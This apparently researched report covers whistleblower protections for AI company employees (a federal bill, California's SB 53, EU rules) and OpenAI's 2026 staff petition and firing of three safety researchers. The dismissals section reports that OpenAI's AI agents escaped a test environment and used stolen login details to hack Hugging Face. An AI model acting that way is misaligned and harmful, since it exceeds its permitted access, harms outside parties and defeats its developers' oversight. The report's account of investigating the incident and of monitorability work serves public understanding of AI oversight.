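The bill lists regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies and members or committees of Congress as the outside recipients of protected disclosures (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would not protect people who sign public letters. AIWI recommends also protecting disclosure to the public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. That addition would bring the bill close to the letter's fourth principle, on publicly sharing confidential information as a last resort.

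The bill was still a proposal in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues also mention a bipartisan draft with whistleblower protections, the Great American AI Act. It appears to be the draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could displace California's protections for AI employees while adding new federal ones. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026.

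### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Its whistleblower sections mainly protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A person who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but a recruiter would not. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

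Covered employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a certain kind, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

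The threshold for catastrophic risk is high, so the transparency rules may matter more in practice. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In June 2024, Hilton worried that OpenAI's teams would not get enough time to carry out the Preparedness Framework, which was then voluntary. If a large developer now does less testing than its published framework requires, it is breaking state law, and a covered employee can report the violation without arguing that it could cause 50 deaths.

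SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where retaliation was hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her, because her concerns may not have met its definition of catastrophic risk.

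Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any of them accused in it. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit to the monthly updates or quarterly reports, but the law requires them regardless. The Attorney General's annual summaries of employee reports begin in 2027, so the public does not yet know how much staff have used the law.

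### The EU rules

EU law protects some disclosures to the public. The 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of many EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends it to breaches of that Act. Article 87 was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

OpenAI summarises the directive in an appendix for its European staff. The law may protect people who go public after they report internally or to an authority and no appropriate action follows in time. It may also protect someone who reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that an authority would expose them to retaliation or let evidence disappear. Former employees, contractors and job applicants can also be protected.

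These conditions resemble the letter's fourth principle more closely than anything in the American laws and bills does. The directive is narrower than the principle in that it covers only reports of possible breaches of EU law. A complaint about poor testing could qualify, because the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. But most of this is of little use to a researcher in San Francisco, and OpenAI applies the appendix only in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees.

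### The four principles in December 2026

| Principle in the letter | At OpenAI | In law |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no interference with vested equity | Partly met: OpenAI dropped the agreements, but staff depend on its promises | Partly met: SB 53 overrides contracts that block reports to authorities, but not bans on public criticism |
| A verifiably anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly met: the hotline is anonymous and can lead to the board, but users cannot verify this anonymity | Partly met: SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel, but no independent organisation |
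| Open criticism, including in public, with trade secrets protected | Partly met: OpenAI protects internal criticism and reports to authorities | Partly met: protection for public criticism is narrow |
| No retaliation for publicly sharing confidential information after other processes fail | Unmet, except where EU law applies | Unmet in the United States, partly met in the EU |

Of the letter's principles, OpenAI comes closest to meeting the one on nondisparagement agreements. Kwon said the company had voided all of these agreements, which would nearly satisfy the principle, but its earlier exception for mutual agreements and its reliance on voluntary promises leave some doubt. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave OpenAI 7 out of 10 for making clear that such agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. Anthropic got 10, and Meta and xAI got zero.

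### Signing a public letter by name

Suppose a current OpenAI employee in San Francisco wants to sign her or his name to a public letter with several colleagues. They write that the company's safety testing is inadequate. OpenAI has broken no law, and the letter discloses nothing confidential.

SB 53 would not protect the signature, because it does not cover disclosures to the public. If the employee works on safety risks and reasonably believes that the poor testing creates a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would protect them for sending the same complaint to the Attorney General, even though OpenAI has broken no law. If they did both and were then fired, OpenAI could argue that it fired them for signing the public letter, which SB 53 does not protect.

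California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also covers employees outside safety jobs. It protects people who give information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of the law, even if they turn out to be wrong. It does not protect a letter to the public about lawful conduct, because the public is not one of those recipients and the letter reports no violation. The California Legislature also preserved the right of employees outside SB 53's narrow definition to use section 1102.5 to report violations of the new transparency rules. So an employee in any job who reasonably thought OpenAI had departed from its published framework could report it to the authorities.

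Federal labour law offers the best chance of protecting the act of signing. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that this can include appeals beyond the employer. A letter with several signatories is clearly joint action, but the Act protects action over employees' own interests at work, which usually don't include the safety of a product for the public. In 1953 the Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. A court might likewise decline to protect a letter that only criticised OpenAI's testing.

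The signatories would have a stronger legal claim if they also asked for protection from retaliation, or complained that they lacked the time to do their jobs properly. The Right to Warn letter was largely about what employees' contracts should allow, a choice of subject that Hammond had found baffling. It therefore probably had a better claim to the Act's protection than a letter purely about the dangers of AI. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Someone who wins a case typically gets their job back with lost pay, but possibly long after the dismissal.

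OpenAI's policy would protect the employee for taking the complaint to a manager, the compliance team, the hotline or a government agency. Outside the EU, the policy contains no explicit promise about public letters. The employee could point out that OpenAI prohibits retaliation against "anyone who raises concerns in good faith" and doesn't specify where the concerns must be raised. OpenAI could reply that it meant concerns raised through the channels it lists. A court also might not treat the policy as binding.

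OpenAI might also dispute that the letter disclosed nothing confidential, since anyone who calls the testing inadequate is usually relying on what they have seen at work. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three employees fired in 2026 say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

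Signing anonymously would make an employee harder to identify, which can help even where the law gives no protection, but it would not bring the letter under any more of these laws. It could also weaken a legal claim, because an employee fired after signing anonymously would normally have to show that the company knew or suspected they had signed.

Anonymity weakens a report to an authority less than it weakens a public letter, because an official can check the information and demand documents from the company, while readers of a letter have little to go on except the names. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. But the new whistleblower protections have changed very little since June 2024 for current employees who want to address the public, and leaving off their names is still one of the few precautions they can take.

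## The 2026 staff petition and the firing of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a petition about slowing down AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed it, compared with the four current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter. Most of the 394 gave their names.

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it asked nothing of OpenAI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards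 and Encode AI, supported the petition, according to Allwork.Space.

OpenAI's management supported the signers. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen signed the petition. Altman did not, but in an interview published the same day he argued that AI developers might need to slow down voluntarily, as The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* (2026) reported. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026). In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress. OpenAI employees who signed were publicly agreeing with the company's leaders, whereas the four in 2024 were asking their employer to give up some of its power over them.

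### Named and anonymous signers

Signers could appear as "Anonymous" next to their employer's name. On the day of the launch, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It gives these figures for the three companies with the most signers:

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
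| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |

At least 272 OpenAI employees therefore signed by name, while none of the four current employees who signed in 2024 did. The launch-day copy doesn't show how many later OpenAI signers gave their names.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed by name, but about a quarter of the signers from Anthropic withheld their names. They are very unlikely to have feared that Amodei would punish them for agreeing with him. Some may have wanted to avoid press attention or been thinking of future employers. A missing name is therefore poor evidence that a signer fears their own company.

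This ordinary reluctance to be named probably doesn't explain the 2024 letter, though. If each of the four current employees had been as likely to withhold their name as an OpenAI signer in 2026, the chance of all four doing so would have been about one in a thousand. At the higher Google rate, it would have been about one in 66. These figures assume that the four decided separately, but they may have agreed to stay anonymous together. Still, people seem to have been more cautious about the 2024 letter, whether because of its subject, the mood at OpenAI that spring, or both. We can't tell which by comparing it with the petition, because both the subject and management's attitude had changed.

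The comments some signers added are better evidence of openness than the signatures. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. This went well beyond the petition and OpenAI's own statement. In 2024 Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI staff were really free to voice such opinions, because he never seemed to see them do it. By July 2026 several had done so under their own names.

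OpenAI staff, however, wrote mostly about the race between companies and countries rather than their employer's conduct. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited OpenAI's recent loss of control over its AI agents as a warning.

Former employees could criticise OpenAI's products more freely than before. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that in February 2026 a researcher who had just quit wrote in the New York Times that ChatGPT's advertising strategy could lead to "manipulating users". The exit agreement that OpenAI abandoned in 2024 would have barred anyone who signed it from ever publishing such an essay.

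### The dismissals of September 2026

Two months after the petition, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had signed it by name: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing". Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have suggested that the petition was the reason, and OpenAI is not known to have punished any of the other signers.

The dispute is mainly about what staff may tell outside safety organisations. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.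 On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators much wider access.

OpenAI fired the three researchers around the end of September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October, and the researchers published their open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They addressed it to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee.

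OpenAI responded on X the next day. It said it had "parted ways" with the researchers after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe what any of the three had done. In a statement to NPR, it added only that they had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to Huo.

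Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job. The researchers add that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during it, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. This required a lot of contact with outsiders. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. On his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety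 organizations". He called this reason a pretext. He also took it to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

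The three also denied leaking to The Information for an article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said there were rumours inside OpenAI that they had shared a board-level memo, but that nobody had ever accused them of this directly.

Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Many people use this setting for ordinary privacy, so it is poor evidence of a leak, but it also makes it harder for the researchers to prove that they shared nothing confidential. The phone checks matter for anonymous signatories too, because they still have to contact a letter's organisers. If OpenAI can examine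 staff's personal phones during an investigation, it may find those messages as well.

The main disagreement is whether OpenAI's policies were clear, as the company says, or still being worked out, as the researchers say. OpenAI could probably settle much of this by publishing the rules that applied to contact with METR, which it could do without revealing secrets. It may have privacy or legal reasons to say little about individual employees, so its silence about what each of them did is weak evidence against it. The researchers' accounts are more specific, but they are defending their reputations, and OpenAI's claim of repeated violations suggests that it knows more than it has said.

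Balesni's account resembles what Aschenbrenner said about the document that OpenAI treated as a leak. Both say they removed anything sensitive and followed normal practice. If they are right, even people trying to respect Achiam's "one red line" on confidential information could not tell what OpenAI would treat as crossing it.

That uncertainty would have given a current employee in 2024 a reason to be careful, but the 2026 firings can't show what would have happened to the four if they had signed by name. OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of mishandling information, and their disputes with the company concern outside evaluators and an executive's inbox. The unnamed signatories endorsed a public letter that disclosed nothing confidential. OpenAI's tolerance of the petition's signers is a closer comparison in one respect, because they signed publicly, but they had management's approval.

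### Fear and openness among the remaining staff

The researchers wrote that communications about their firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They worried that safety problems would go unreported inside the company and that staff would avoid outside experts. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

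They had left OpenAI before they wrote this, so they were relying on what current staff told them. Their claim is plausible because the firings were sudden and public and the company gave little explanation. But only about a week had passed, and staff who were afraid would be unlikely to confirm it publicly.

In the same letter, the researchers said that until the week of their dismissal, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They added that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. This is some evidence that OpenAI staff had not been constantly afraid since 2024, because the researchers had just lost their jobs and had little reason to flatter the company. However, they had some reason to praise the old culture, since they were asking OpenAI to restore it and wanted to stay on good terms with colleagues.

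Their testimony probably does not cover June 2024. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 but did not return until 2025. All three say they began work on a paper about monitoring AI reasoning before they joined OpenAI, and that paper came out in July 2025. So they can describe the culture of roughly their last year there, when it may have been better than in spring 2024. They also worked on safety, and people in other departments may have had a different experience.

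OpenAI denied that it punishes dissent. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. One recommendation was that OpenAI clearly set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help current staff more than another assurance that they are free to speak, because staff could check whether a planned conversation was allowed. OpenAI does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

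### Criticism and questions from Congress

OpenAI's critics saw the firings as evidence that AI companies can't police themselves. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed an accord with the White House two days before the firings. Its four commitments included working with an independent outside evaluator. OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators, they wrote, and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They added that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and argued that under a voluntary system a company will share only what it wants to.

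The contradiction is less clear than Scorah and Koch make it sound. A company can welcome evaluators and still insist on deciding what its staff tell them. The argument is strongest for Korbak, because OpenAI had chosen him to talk to METR, and it hardly applies to Wang, who was fired over an email. Scorah and Koch also help AI whistleblowers for a living, so they are not neutral. But their broader point doesn't depend on who is right about the firings. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI acted fairly because OpenAI holds almost all the evidence.

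On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reported that they called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which doesn't fit the researchers' account that they were doing their jobs and disclosed nothing confidential. The promise would still add protection, because neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists outside evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report.

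The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is right, these employees were willing to speak up inside the company, and the failure was in how executives responded. The Right to Warn signatories had this kind of case in mind when they asked for a way to take concerns further.

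The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly by early December 2026, and no lawsuit by the researchers or independent finding about their dismissals has come to light.
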